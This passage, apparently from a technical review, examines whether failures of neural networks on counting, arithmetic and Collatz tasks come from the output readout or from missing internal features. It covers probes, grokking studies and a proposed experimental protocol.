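The 60.3% comes from a version of the rows that Garcia trained to outscore the non-digit tokens as well. The 83.1% is an average over five runs trained on a mixture of counting and addition. Three runs trained only on this counting task scored between 94.5% and 97.0%.

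Retraining the nine rows leaves every hidden state unchanged, so the rise from 13.7% to 60.7% must come from the head. This retraining amounts to fitting a nine-class linear probe to the final state and installing it in the model.

The zero in free generation is a poor measure of counting. In a separate test with a limit of eight tokens, the original model nearly always wrote a digit, whereas the model with retrained rows never did. When Garcia allowed that model to write only digits, it scored 59.2%, so the new rows mostly lead it to the right digit but don't make it write one.

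The original head also works well in the model's usual format. When Garcia put the questions in a chat format and let the model write several tokens, it got 91% right, although its first token was the right digit only 22% of the time because it usually began with reasoning. Installing rows that Garcia had trained on the artificial prompts cut the 91% to 45.6%. The head therefore fails in a narrow set of cases, when a prompt requires a digit where the model would ordinarily write something else.

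### Does the count reach the position that the head reads?

The R² of 0.997 comes from an average over the positions where the paragraph mentions the animals, but the head reads only the last position. The count could be present at the mentions but never reach that last position. That would be a failure of attention, which no change to the head could fix.

Garcia's other measurements show that the count reaches the last position. Probes there had an R² of at least 0.99 from layer 2 onward, except in the final layer, where Garcia reports 0.974. Even an R² that high can leave many digits wrong. If the counts from 1 to 9 are equally common, their variance is 6.67. An R² of 0.974 leaves 2.6% of that, or 0.17, unexplained, so the typical error is about 0.42. Rounding gives the right digit only if the error is below 0.5, which happens about 77% of the time if the errors are normally distributed.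 The same calculation for a probe with an R² of 0.993 predicts 98%, close to the 96% that Garcia measured.

After the attention repair, the final-layer R² was 0.998, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.12 and almost perfect rounding. The repair therefore made the count clearer in the final state, so its success doesn't show that the readout alone was at fault. It doesn't show that attention was at fault either. In a single-seed comparison, adapting the feed-forward networks instead gave 96.0% in free generation, against 63.5% for the attention repair. Either repair teaches the model the task, and the model can learn it in a part that didn't cause the failure.

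Garcia reports that a nine-class linear classifier on the final states was 100% accurate, but on the prompts of the main tests the best retrained rows reached only 67.5%. Both are linear maps from a final state to nine scores, so the difference must come from the prompts or the training method. The prompts matter, because nine retrained rows reached 93.8% on another set of counting questions. Garcia attributes the shortfall in the main tests to competition from the rest of the vocabulary, but that can't explain a score that compares only the digits with one another. The 60.7% is probably best taken as a lower limit on what a better head could do with these states.

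### What a cosine near zero means

Garcia explains the failure geometrically. If the final state moves along some direction as the count rises, and a row of the output head is at right angles to that direction, then that row gives its digit the same score for every count. The cosine between the probe's direction and the rows for number tokens averaged 0.016 in absolute value and was at most 0.032 at any layer.

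Unrelated directions give the same result. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, when d is 4,096. Garcia's baseline with random directions was 0.013, and a statistical test could not distinguish the probe's direction from a random one. The measurement therefore shows that the head is not tuned to the probe's direction, but it does not show that training specially hid the count from the head. A probe for the token that the model was about to write had a cosine of 0.115, so alignment is clearly possible in a space this large.

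The probe's direction may also be the wrong direction to measure. A regression finds the direction that best cancels unrelated variation, which can differ from the direction in which the states move as the count rises. In the earlier erasure example with the state (s + u, u), the best probe used the direction (1, −1), but a change in parity moved the state along (1, 0). The head's scores depend on how the state moves. Garcia estimated the direction of this movement from differences between average states in the last few layers and found a cosine of 0.038, about three times the random baseline. The digits' scores may therefore have responded to the count, but too weakly to pick the right digit.

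### Ten apples

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five language models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times. The answers depended on the model and sometimes on what separated the words:

| Model | Answer with spaces | Answer with commas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 |
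| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 |

Each cell represents a single prompt, since ten random seeds all gave the same answer. The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B is also uncertain, because Venkatesh reports elsewhere in the paper that no separator led this model to the right answer. The result for Llama-3.2-3B is clearer, because commas, line breaks and vertical bars all did.

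This rescue shows that the model's head can write "10" in reply to the question, but not that the model had the right count when the separators were spaces. Changing the separators changes the input to every layer, so the model may have counted correctly only with the commas.

The evidence for a correct count in the failing runs comes from probes at the last position. Venkatesh fitted them to 13 prompts containing lists of 3 to 15 words. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes' R² was above 0.99 from the first layer onward and 0.997 at the layer where the wrong answer took hold.

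In these prompts, though, the count equals the length of the list, which is easy to detect. Suppose an attention head spreads its weight evenly over n apples and 30 other tokens. The apples' share is then n/(n + 30), which is 25.0% for ten apples and 26.8% for eleven. A straight line fitted to this share predicts n from 3 to 15 with an R² of 0.99. An untrained network might therefore pass the same test, but Venkatesh reports no comparison with one.

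Answers to another prompt also suggest that length and count are hard to separate. When Venkatesh replaced the fifth apple with a banana, none of the five models gave the right answer, 9, in the version with spaces. Qwen2.5-3B, which had counted ten apples correctly, still answered 10.

Venkatesh then looked for the source of the wrong answers by applying the output head to intermediate states, a technique called the logit lens. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top digit token was "12" before the feed-forward network in layer 14 and "8" after it. The state going into that network gave "12" for every list length tested from 8 to 15, so judging by the head's output, the network replaced one fixed answer with another. Venkatesh instead describes the change as overwriting a correct count. Setting the network's output to zero left the answer for ten apples at 8 and changed the answer for eight apples from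 8, which was correct, to 7.

The experiment on Llama-3.2-3B is more convincing. Venkatesh replaced the output of the feed-forward network in layer 26 with its average over lists of different words, and the answers then followed the count:

| Apples in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after the replacement | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Replacing the output of layer 26 with an average brought every answer within one of the correct number, whereas the intact model had answered 14 for ten apples. The rest of the network must have supplied a fairly good estimate, which the layer's original output obscured. However, the result depends on the replacement, since using zeros instead of the average left the answer for ten apples at 14.

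### Counting actions in video

Comparing a probe with the head is fairer if both use exactly the same state. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) does this with models that answer questions about video. It uses 32,233 clips made from exercise videos, each with 1 to 20 complete repetitions of a movement, and 10,000 artificial clips in which, for example, a disc flashes or a pendulum swings a known number of times.

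The general-purpose models did badly on high counts. For clips of real exercise with 14 to 20 repetitions, the best of the seven was within one of the correct count 22.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for a program built to count repetitions.

Khoshnoodi and Bargal then fitted a 20-class linear classifier to the final state at the last prompt position in the two strongest general models. The head computes the first token of the answer from the same state and is also linear, apart from a normalisation step. They trained the probe on 1,000 labelled clips and tested it on clips from different source videos.

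| Model and clips | Average error, answer | Average error, probe | Within one, answer | Within one, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, real | 3.91 | 2.49 | 37.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, real | 7.88 | 3.05 | 24.2% | 44.7% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, artificial | 7.75 | 0.62 | 16.1% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, artificial | 7.77 | 0.59 | 17.5% | 92.5% |

The test sets contain about the same number of clips for each count, so always answering 10 would give an average error of 5.0. The model's average error was higher than that in three of the four rows. The probe had an advantage because its training labels revealed that the counts run from 1 to 20, which the prompt did not mention.

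Knowing the range can't explain the whole gap. After Khoshnoodi and Bargal controlled for the length of the real clips, the probe's predictions for Cosmos-Reason2 still had a correlation of 0.71 with the true count, compared with 0.33 for the model's answers. Knowing the range would help rule out absurd guesses but do much less to put the clips in the right order.

The number in the final state is only approximate. On real clips, the probe gave exactly the right count about 25% of the time for Cosmos-Reason2 and 22% for Qwen3-VL. For Cosmos-Reason2, the average error was already down to 2.91 after the first layer, compared with 2.49 at the end, so the later layers added little that a linear probe could use. For Qwen3-VL, the error fell more, from 4.09 to 3.05.

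The head and the probe also have slightly different tasks. These models write 10 to 19 as two tokens, so at the position in question the head predicts only the first digit, which is 1 for 11 of the 20 possible counts. To make the comparison fairer, Khoshnoodi and Bargal looked at the scores of the words "one" to "twenty", each a single token. The top word was usually "fifteen" for Qwen3-VL and "eighteen" for Cosmos-Reason2, whatever the true count. But the prompt asked for an integer, so there was no particular reason to expect sensible scores for these words.

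The striking results on artificial clips need the most caution. The models receive 16 frames from each four-second clip, so above eight repetitions there are fewer than two frames per repetition. If the frames are exactly a quarter of a second apart, a disc that pulses 16 times looks the same in all of them, and a pendulum that swings 12 times can look like one that swings four times. For that pendulum, 4 would be a reasonable answer from the frames the model received. The probe could still learn from its labels which small irregularities go with which count.

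Clips with one to six repetitions avoid this problem because their length does not reveal the count. On these clips, the models' answers were within one of the true count 54% of the time for Cosmos-Reason2 and 58% for Qwen3-VL, compared with 92% and 94% for the probes. The gap is smaller than in the table but still large.

### The right digit of a wrong sum

A probe might also succeed by working out the answer itself. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested for this in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model that writes numbers one digit at a time. They gave it pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000, so its first output token was the hundreds digit. It got 3,329 of nearly 320,000 sums wrong (about 1%), and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of those errors.

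Sun and colleagues fitted probes to the hidden state at the equals sign, using 800 sums, about half of which the model got wrong. In the last few layers, the better probes predicted the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy. Separate probes predicted the true digit with more than 90% accuracy.

The second figure covers the whole set, including the sums the model got right. A probe that was perfect on those could reach 90% overall with only 80% accuracy on the model's errors, which would still be far better than chance.

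It is surprisingly easy for a linear classifier to add. Let x = (a + b)/100, and give each possible hundreds digit s the score

s·x − s(s + 1)/2.

Going from s − 1 to s raises the score by x − s, so the score rises until s passes x and is highest when s is x rounded down. For 327 + 471 = 798, x is 7.98 and the digits 6, 7 and 8 score 26.88, 27.86 and 27.84, so 7 scores highest by 0.02. Since x is a weighted sum of the six input digits, a linear classifier that can recover those digits could find the answer even if the model had not computed it.

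To test whether the probes for the sum were adding the input digits themselves, Sun and colleagues trained probes with a hidden layer to recover those digits at layer 5. Accuracy was between 88% and 100% for each digit, but probes for the sum became accurate only in much deeper layers. If they had been doing the addition, they should have succeeded earlier.

This is good evidence that the probe doesn't do the whole calculation, but the probe might still finish one that the model has partly done. Later layers might also represent the input digits in a form that is easier for the probe to use. A linear regression, which would succeed if x were easy to recover, did poorly at every layer. That makes it less likely that the probe is simply doing the addition, although a bad fit could also explain the result. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information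 about the answer. Training the same classifiers directly on the input digits, with the same 560 examples, would show how much of the calculation they can do alone.

The choice of sums is a more serious problem. Sun and colleagues chose them so that the model got half of them wrong, which fixed the head's accuracy at about 50%. Almost any other way of reading the same state would do better on such a set if it made different mistakes. With the prompt they used, the model was 98.6% accurate on ordinary sums. A probe would have to beat that figure on a random sample to show that the head generally leaves information unused.

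In the same paper, Sun and colleagues used a probe to flag suspect steps in word problems and asked the model to redo them. The best prompt corrected 21 (11.8%) of the 178 flagged steps that really were wrong. If the model had held the right digit and only slipped in writing it, these errors should have been easier to correct.

Probes have also recovered correct answers when models made errors in other operations. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, used a probe built for the wave-like patterns in which language models represent numbers. In Llama 3.2 3B, it recovered the correct result in 56.8% of subtraction errors, 26.3% of multiplication errors and 94.4% of division errors. These figures rest on a lenient criterion, since the probe had to succeed at only one layer, and a result that appears in a middle layer may be gone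 by the last.

In a further experiment, Štefánik and colleagues corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors by pushing hidden states towards a vector representing the right answer. This shows that the output depends on such vectors. But the researchers supplied the answer, so the model may not have held it beforehand.

### A secret in the weights

Saxena and Lauter, in *How do Small Transformer Models Learn Hard Math Tasks?* (2026), describe a model that is almost never exactly right and still gives away what it has learned. The task is Learning With Errors, a problem that underlies several newer encryption schemes. There is a secret list of numbers s. An attacker sees many random lists a, each with a number

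b = a·s + e (mod q),

where e is a small random error. The models are small transformers with an encoder and no decoder, and they train to predict b from a. Their exact accuracy is close to zero, but an attacker can recover s from them.

*SALSA VERDE* (2023), an earlier attack of this kind, shows how that is possible. It adds some number K to one entry of a and compares the model's predictions before and after the change. If the matching entry of s is zero, a·s does not change, so the predictions should be close. For example, if s = (1, 0, 1) and a = (5, 8, 3), then a·s = 8. Adding 4 to the second entry of a leaves the result at 8, while adding 4 to the first makes it 12. A model that predicts 9 for the original a, 9 after the first of these changes and 13 after the second is wrong every time, but the differences still show that the first entry of s is 1 and the second is 0. *SALSA PICANTE*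 (2023) notes that its own version of the test also needs consistent predictions rather than accurate ones, so it can work early in training.

So the output can be informative even when exact match is near zero. Exact match is especially harsh here because of the random error e in b. If e had a standard deviation of 3, someone who knew the secret and predicted a·s would match b exactly only about 13% of the time.

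Saxena and Lauter traced the secret, s, to the vectors that mark each position in the input. When they added a penalty that pushes most of the vectors' entries towards zero, they could read s directly from the vectors. These vectors are weights, so they stay the same for every input. The secret is a rule for finding answers, whereas the counting probes tested for the answer to one particular prompt. The model would still have to multiply and add to get from s to a·s, so finding s in the weights doesn't show that the right b was ever in a hidden state.

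### Which cases isolate the readout?

Khoshnoodi and Bargal's comparison isolates the readout best, at least for real videos and for artificial clips with few repetitions. The probe and the head use the same state, both are essentially linear, and the model fails in its normal answer format. The count that the head fails to output is only approximate.

Garcia's retrained rows are the only repair among these studies that changes just the head, and they more than quadruple the model's accuracy at choosing a digit. They rank second rather than first because the original head does well when the model can answer in its usual way. The attention repair would rank much lower because it also changes the states that the head receives.

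Sun and colleagues use the right position and predict exactly the token that the head must write, but their choice of sums is biased against the head. Venkatesh's probes are weaker evidence, because the length of the list could explain their success. The best evidence in that study comes from replacing a feed-forward network in Llama-3.2-3B, and it points to a late layer rather than the head. Saxena and Lauter's result ranks last because it does not concern the readout of an answer.

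None of the four studies that probed for a count or a sum reports the same probe on an untrained network. This omission seriously weakens the claim that a model has computed the number, but it matters less for the claim that the head could have output it, because any number that a linear map can recover from the final state is available to the head, regardless of where it came from.

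## When is a missing feature or computation the obstacle?

Retraining the output head can correct a wrong answer only if the layers below supply the information the head needs. In several arithmetic tasks they don't, because training builds the necessary features late or not at all. These tasks give the strongest support to the encoder hypothesis.

### Waiting for the embeddings

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, proposed that a network generalises only once its input vectors have the right structure. Their toy model adds whole numbers from 0 to 9. Each number i has a trainable vector E_i, its embedding. The model adds two embeddings and passes the result to a small network, the decoder:

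answer(a, b) = Dec(E_a + E_b).

The embedding table acts as the encoder. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. If the embeddings are random, E_5 + E_9 is an arbitrary point, and training on 6 + 8 doesn't teach the decoder to output 14 there. If E_5 + E_9 equals E_6 + E_8, the decoder receives the same input for both sums and must give the same answer. When the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, all sums with the same answer give the decoder the same input, so one training example of each answer is enough to cover the rest.

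Training can produce this structure because two examples with the same answer have the same target. A decoder that gives different outputs for different inputs can fit both examples only if their summed vectors are equal, so training to reduce the error moves the embeddings towards this structure. But a flexible decoder can learn a separate response to each training example. The error then disappears before the embeddings have moved far, and the model has memorised its training set.

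Liu and colleagues tested this by training the embeddings and the decoder at separate learning rates, using 45 of the 55 possible sums:

| Embeddings | Decoder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Fast | Memorises the training sums |
| Moderately faster than the decoder | Moderate | Generalises with little delay |
| Fast | Extremely slow | Generalises after a long delay |

They also varied the decoder's weight decay. Grokking occurred at settings between those that led to quick generalisation and those that led to memorisation. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, applying weight decay only to the decoder made the model generalise much earlier. Heavy decoder dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made it generalise in under 1,000 steps and removed the delay.

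The decoder matters a great deal in these experiments, but mainly because it can learn too fast, whereas under the decoder hypothesis for Collatz models it learns too slowly. Lowering the decoder's learning rate should lengthen the plateau if the decoder is the slow part, but could shorten it if the decoder memorises before the encoder has found useful features.

The last row of the table shows that a slow decoder can also cause a delay, so the theory doesn't rule out a decoder bottleneck. The toy model is also very simple. It adds the embeddings by design, so its decoder never has to learn to combine them. With only ten held-out sums, 90% accuracy means at most one mistake. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) examines competing speeds in modular arithmetic, and whether measured rates of memorisation and generalisation predict the model size at which grokking begins.

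### Modular addition during the plateau

Embeddings on a line suit ordinary addition, but a circle is a better fit for addition modulo 113, where 112 + 1 = 0. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer uses circles to do this addition.

The embeddings represent a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The next layers combine the values for a and b into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The output map then gives each possible answer c the score

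s(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is a + b modulo 113. The main network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only k = 14, an answer that was wrong by 8 would score 0.998 of the maximum, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so combining frequencies separates the right answer from the others.

Erasing any of the five frequencies from the trained network's scores raised its loss sharply, while erasing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. This is good causal evidence that the network relies on these frequencies.

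Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to follow training. Restricted loss is the loss when the scores keep only these frequencies and a constant. Excluded loss is the training loss with these frequencies removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

| Epochs | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls on training examples only | High | Falls |
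| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly on held-out examples | Continues to fall | Levels off |

The network was therefore replacing memorised answers with a general method for 8,000 epochs, while its ordinary loss hardly changed. This supports the encoder hypothesis, because the network was building the method during much of the plateau.

The end of the plateau is harder to classify. Held-out accuracy jumped only after the method had formed, while weight decay was removing what remained of the memorised solution. Shortly before the jump, the right answer was apparently contributing to the scores but was outweighed by other contributions, which looks more like a failure to output the answer than a missing computation.

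However, calculating the restricted loss requires the scores for all 12,769 input pairs, including the 30% in the training set. An output head processes only one input at a time, so it might not be able to separate the useful part of the scores from the rest. Retraining the head at epoch 9,000, with everything below it frozen, would show whether it could.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a similar situation in a simpler model. The model can learn nearly the right weight for the one useful feature, yet leftover contributions from irrelevant features keep its accuracy below the required level. A delay after the feature has formed therefore does not necessarily mean that the decoder is failing to use it.

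Other recent work concerns how the frequencies arise. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network, and that their initial sizes and phases determine which one wins. Weight decay later prunes the frequencies that the solution doesn't need. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) derives such frequencies from statistics of the training data to explain why training finds them at all.

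Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

MED = (1/p) Σ_i ‖E_{i+1} − E_i‖,

where p is the modulus. They report that it closely tracks the test loss. But halving every embedding would also halve this measure without changing their arrangement, so some of the match may only reflect weight decay shrinking the embeddings.

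### A delay with no slow decoder

In a neural network, the features and the readout usually learn together, so it is hard to tell which one is slow. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, avoided this problem by using a kernel method, which predicts an answer from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs.

In one version, the similarity of two inputs x and x′ is

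K(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²,

where the matrix M determines which features count. The method repeats two steps. It first solves exactly for the predictor that fits every training example. It then measures how that predictor's outputs respond to small changes in each input coordinate, and uses the result to update M. The readout is therefore never behind, because the method refits it completely after every change to the features.

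At the start, M is the identity matrix, and each input is a pair of one-hot vectors. The similarity then depends only on how many of the two numbers match. The pair (5, 9) has some similarity to (5, 2) but none to (6, 8), although 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 have the same answer. A perfect fit to the training examples is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

On arithmetic modulo 61, training accuracy was 100% at every iteration, while test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight iterations and then rose quickly to 100%. The test loss was also flat at first, so the jump in accuracy didn't come only from scoring answers as right or wrong. While the test loss was still flat, M was approaching a pattern in which the entry linking a to b depends only on their sum or difference, and its distance from that pattern fell almost linearly.

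Mallinar and colleagues then supplied such features from the start, using random numbers arranged in the same pattern. An ordinary kernel method, which cannot learn features, now generalised. With these features, neural networks trained on 17.5% of the possible pairs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs. Without them, the networks did not reach it within 3,000 epochs.

Slow features are therefore enough to produce grokking without a slow decoder, though this doesn't prove they cause every such delay. The exact fit is only the best fit for this type of predictor, so a different decoder might still do better. For example, a six-layer decoder with enough examples could learn modular addition from one-hot inputs. But fitting the same readout faster could not have helped, because the fit was already exact.

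Experiments with transformers also connect the delay to changing features. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 117 and controlled its effective learning rate, the learning rate relative to the size of the weights. Raising this rate to 0.01 made the features change quickly and triggered generalisation, even after several hundred thousand steps at a lower rate. Raising it only to 0.001 had neither effect.

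But a change in features was not always enough. When Lyle and colleagues added a layer that rescaled the hidden states, the network did not generalise until they also reduced the scale of the inputs to attention. The higher learning rate affected every layer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the important changes were in the layers that form the features or in those that use them.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) describes the typical delay in grokking as a period in which a network fits its training data with nearly fixed features before it starts to learn new ones. It also warns that grokking may be absent for several reasons: the features may never start to change, may form so early that there is no delay, or may settle into a form that doesn't generalise.

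### Multiplication without the running sum

Some networks never form the features they need. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer decoder-only transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers, writing the units digit first. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of complete answers. The errors fell mainly on the middle digits, so nearly every answer contained at least one. If errors were independent, the same per-digit accuracy would make about 19% of eight-digit answers completely correct.

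The model did equally poorly on its 80,800 training examples. Because it had not fitted them, this is not grokking, and the immediate problem can't be a lack of examples to generalise from. A 12-layer model did no better.

The middle digits are hard because they depend on many pairs of input digits. Number the digits a_0, a_1 and so on from the right, and do the same for b. Bai and colleagues define a running sum at each place k,

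ĉ_k = Σ_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k−1},

where r_{k−1} is the carry from the previous place. The output digit is the remainder of ĉ_k divided by 10, and the next carry is ĉ_k/10 rounded down. For 173 × 255 = 44,115, the calculation is:

| Place | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3·5 = 15 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Tens | 3·5 + 7·5 = 50 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3·2 + 7·5 + 1·5 = 46 | 5 | 51 | 1 |
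| Thousands | 7·2 + 1·5 = 19 | 5 | 24 | 4 |
| Ten thousands | 1·2 = 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Bai and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on examples that at first included written working. They removed part of the working after each epoch until only the question and answer remained. This model reached 100% accuracy, so the architecture can do the calculation and write the result. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions, and its second layer collected the results needed for each output digit.

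The ordinary model lacked this structure. When Bai and colleagues changed one of the earlier input digits, the scores for the middle output digits did not change as they should have. Linear regressions on the last layer's hidden states just after attention also recovered the running sum much less accurately than in the successful model.

Finally, they repaired the ordinary training method. They attached small linear regressions to two attention heads in the second layer and added their error to the training loss:

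L = L_digits + λ · (mean squared error in predicting ĉ_k).

The two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy without writing out intermediate steps. The repair trained the attention layers to supply the running sum, and the rest of the network learned to turn that sum into a digit from the ordinary loss.

This is stronger evidence about the cause than a successful repair alone. In the counting model Qwen3-8B, adapting the attention layers greatly improved the answers even though the count was already in the final state. But in the multiplication model, the probes had shown before the repair that the missing quantity was hard to recover. A linear probe might still have missed a running sum stored in a nonlinear form. To check, one could freeze the failing model's attention layers and retrain everything after them.

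*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the digits in a single row. If the products of digit pairs are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This is compatible with the result of Bai and colleagues, because a different layout can make the missing computation much easier to learn, just as a different base does for the Collatz step.

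### The right calculation with the wrong number of loops

Charton's models for the long Collatz step mostly calculated correctly but looped the wrong number of times, so their wrong answers alone help to identify the missing computation. The calculation starts with an odd number n, applies (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd. If the first loop runs k times and the second k′ times, the answer is

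κ(n) = ((3/2)^k (n + 1) − 1)/2^(k′).

For 173, the first loop runs once and gives 260. The second loop runs twice and gives 130, then 65. Charton's base-11 model had learned to halve only once, so on an input like 173 it would answer 130.

In odd bases, about 70% of wrong answers were the right answer multiplied by 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two. The base-27 model wrote an even number for a quarter of its test inputs, although the right answer is always odd. Most of the remaining errors came from using too small a value of k.

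These errors largely rule out the possibility that the decoder had trouble writing out the answer. The inputs ranged up to 10¹², so a wrong answer that is an exact multiple of the right one usually has many digits, and the decoder got every digit right for the calculation it was doing.

A shortage of training data is also an unlikely explanation. The models trained on about 300 million random examples, yet accuracy stayed low in bases 3 and 11. Long loops are rare in random data, so Charton also tried training sets with many more examples of large k. Odd-base models then scored close to zero, and even-base models mostly stayed the same or got worse.

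The obstacle seems to be control, meaning the choice of how many times to run each loop. But a failure of control could come from a missing feature. The loop lengths depend on the last binary digits of n. In bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the model can get these binary digits from the last few input digits. In an odd base, the binary digits depend on every input digit, as parity does.

Charton tested this part of the task separately by training models to output only k and k′. Models using the five bases that are powers of two were 100% accurate. Odd-base models always output k = 1 and k′ = 1, which is correct for 25% of inputs. Two small numbers are easier to output than a long one, so the odd-base models' failure is further evidence against an output problem.

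What a network learns depends on the training task as well as its architecture. The base-9 model was about 83% accurate on the full step, so it must have distinguished several loop lengths, but the same architecture learned nothing useful when Charton trained it to predict the lengths directly. Charton suggests that training got stuck because always giving the same answer gets at least one of the two lengths right 75% of the time, and small changes to the model do little to improve on that.

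None of this shows where in the network the choice of loop length fails. The models had four encoder layers and one decoder layer, and Charton studied only their answers. The encoder might represent k′ correctly for an input that the decoder treats as if k′ were 1. A probe for k′ would be much more informative here than the parity probe was in base 8, because in base 11 k′ can't be read directly from the raw digits.

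The rare errors in the best bases are different. In bases 24 and 32, most wrong answers were within 1% of the right one, usually with the first and last few digits correct and the middle ones wrong. The models evidently used roughly the right loop lengths in these cases, so an arithmetic or output error is more plausible.

### Telling a missing feature from a readout failure

The clearest method is to freeze the hidden states, fit a new readout, and test it on held-out inputs that the model gets wrong. If the new readout gives the right answers, the original readout was the obstacle. If it fails, but a readout of the same design succeeds after the lower layers have changed, the original states lacked something this kind of readout needed.

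The kernel experiment fits the second description, because even an exactly refitted readout had near-zero accuracy until the features changed. The multiplication result also fits it, though less certainly, because the probes were linear. The best counting results fit the first description, because a new linear classifier was more accurate than the video models' output head on the same final states.

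For the one-step Collatz task, the October snapshot sweep also fits the second description, because new decoders did much better on later encoders. But its scores combine all held-out inputs. Separate results for odd inputs with long carries would show whether the later encoder helped most on the cases the plateau model got wrong.

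## How should a test of the decoder bottleneck be designed?

Gomezjurado's three versions already contain many of the experiments a good test needs, but their training data, budgets and checkpoints differ too much to combine the results. The protocol below runs these experiments under the same conditions. A step counts as new if none of the studies discussed so far includes it.

| Step | Status |
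|---|---|
| Train on a fixed set of distinct integers | Published |
| Probe for quantities that depend on several input digits | Published for the leading digit of the answer and for carries in addition, new for carries in the Collatz step |
| Pair random, plateau and converged encoders with fresh, rewound and converged decoders, at two data sizes | Partly published |
| Train one part alone from a plateau checkpoint | New |
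| Count the steps or examples that a fresh decoder needs to reach 90% | Adapted from a published measure |
| Tune the learning rate separately for each pair | New for these models |
| Replace the encoder with hand-built features | Published for modular addition, new for the Collatz step |
| Report every seed | Published advice |

### Training integers and probe targets

The test set should exclude every integer that any encoder or decoder in the comparison was trained on. Gomezjurado followed this rule in the October version, so the high scores of new decoders on trained encoders can't come from test answers that were in the encoder's training data.

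The small training set can stay at 1,000 integers up to 10,000, where the delay first appeared. For the large set, 50,000 integers up to 200,000 would be enough for a random encoder to succeed. The converged encoder should come from a model trained on that wider range, unlike the one used in October.

Carries make good probe targets, but only on selected inputs. In base 8, the carry out of a digit depends on the carry into it only if the digit is 2 or 5. If the three possible incoming carries are equally common, the best guess from a 2 or a 5 alone is right two-thirds of the time. Guessing every carry from its digit alone is therefore right 3/4 + 1/4 · 2/3, or about 92%, of the time.

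A probe score of 92% over all odd inputs would show nothing about carrying. On inputs with a 2 or 5 in the relevant place, the same score would be far above the 67% achievable from that digit alone, and it would be evidence of learning if a probe on an untrained encoder scored much lower.

### Pairing encoders with decoders

An ordinary training run provides two checkpoints, one from step 20,000, in the middle of the plateau, and one from after convergence. Together with random starting weights, these give three encoders and three decoders, which form nine pairs. The encoder stays frozen in every pair. A fresh decoder trains from random weights, and a rewound decoder trains from its weights at step 20,000. The converged decoder also stays frozen, and only a linear map between it and the encoder trains, as in model stitching.

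The plateau encoder and the rewound decoder come from the same saved model, so training them together continues the original run with the encoder frozen. If the encoder was already good enough at step 20,000, accuracy should jump at about the same time as it would have without the freeze.

The reverse experiment freezes the decoder at step 20,000 and trains only the encoder. A third continuation trains both. All three start from identical weights, so any difference in their results comes from which parts were trained.

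### The cost of training a decoder

The comparisons need a common measure. For a frozen encoder E and a training set of N distinct integers, let A(s) be the held-out exact match of a fresh decoder after s steps. The decoder cost of E is

C(E, N) = min { s : A(s) ≥ 90% }.

One can also fix the number of training steps and find the smallest number of examples, N, that lets the model reach 90% accuracy. Accuracy in these models sometimes dips and recovers, so it should stay above 90% for several checkpoints before the result is accepted.

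The version measured in examples is close to what Whitney and colleagues call ε sample complexity. They also allow an accuracy target in place of a loss target. If no predictor reaches the target, they report a lower bound instead of a ranking.

Their experiment on handwritten digits shows why the lower bound is useful. With 60 labelled images, features from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and rebuild images) gave a lower loss than raw pixels or features from a network trained on photographs. With 31,936 images, they gave the highest loss of the three. At 60 images, the sample-complexity measure gave only a lower bound of "more than 60" for all three. With the larger set, it gave 3,395 images for the photograph network, 31,936 for the pixels and more than 31,936 for the autoencoder.

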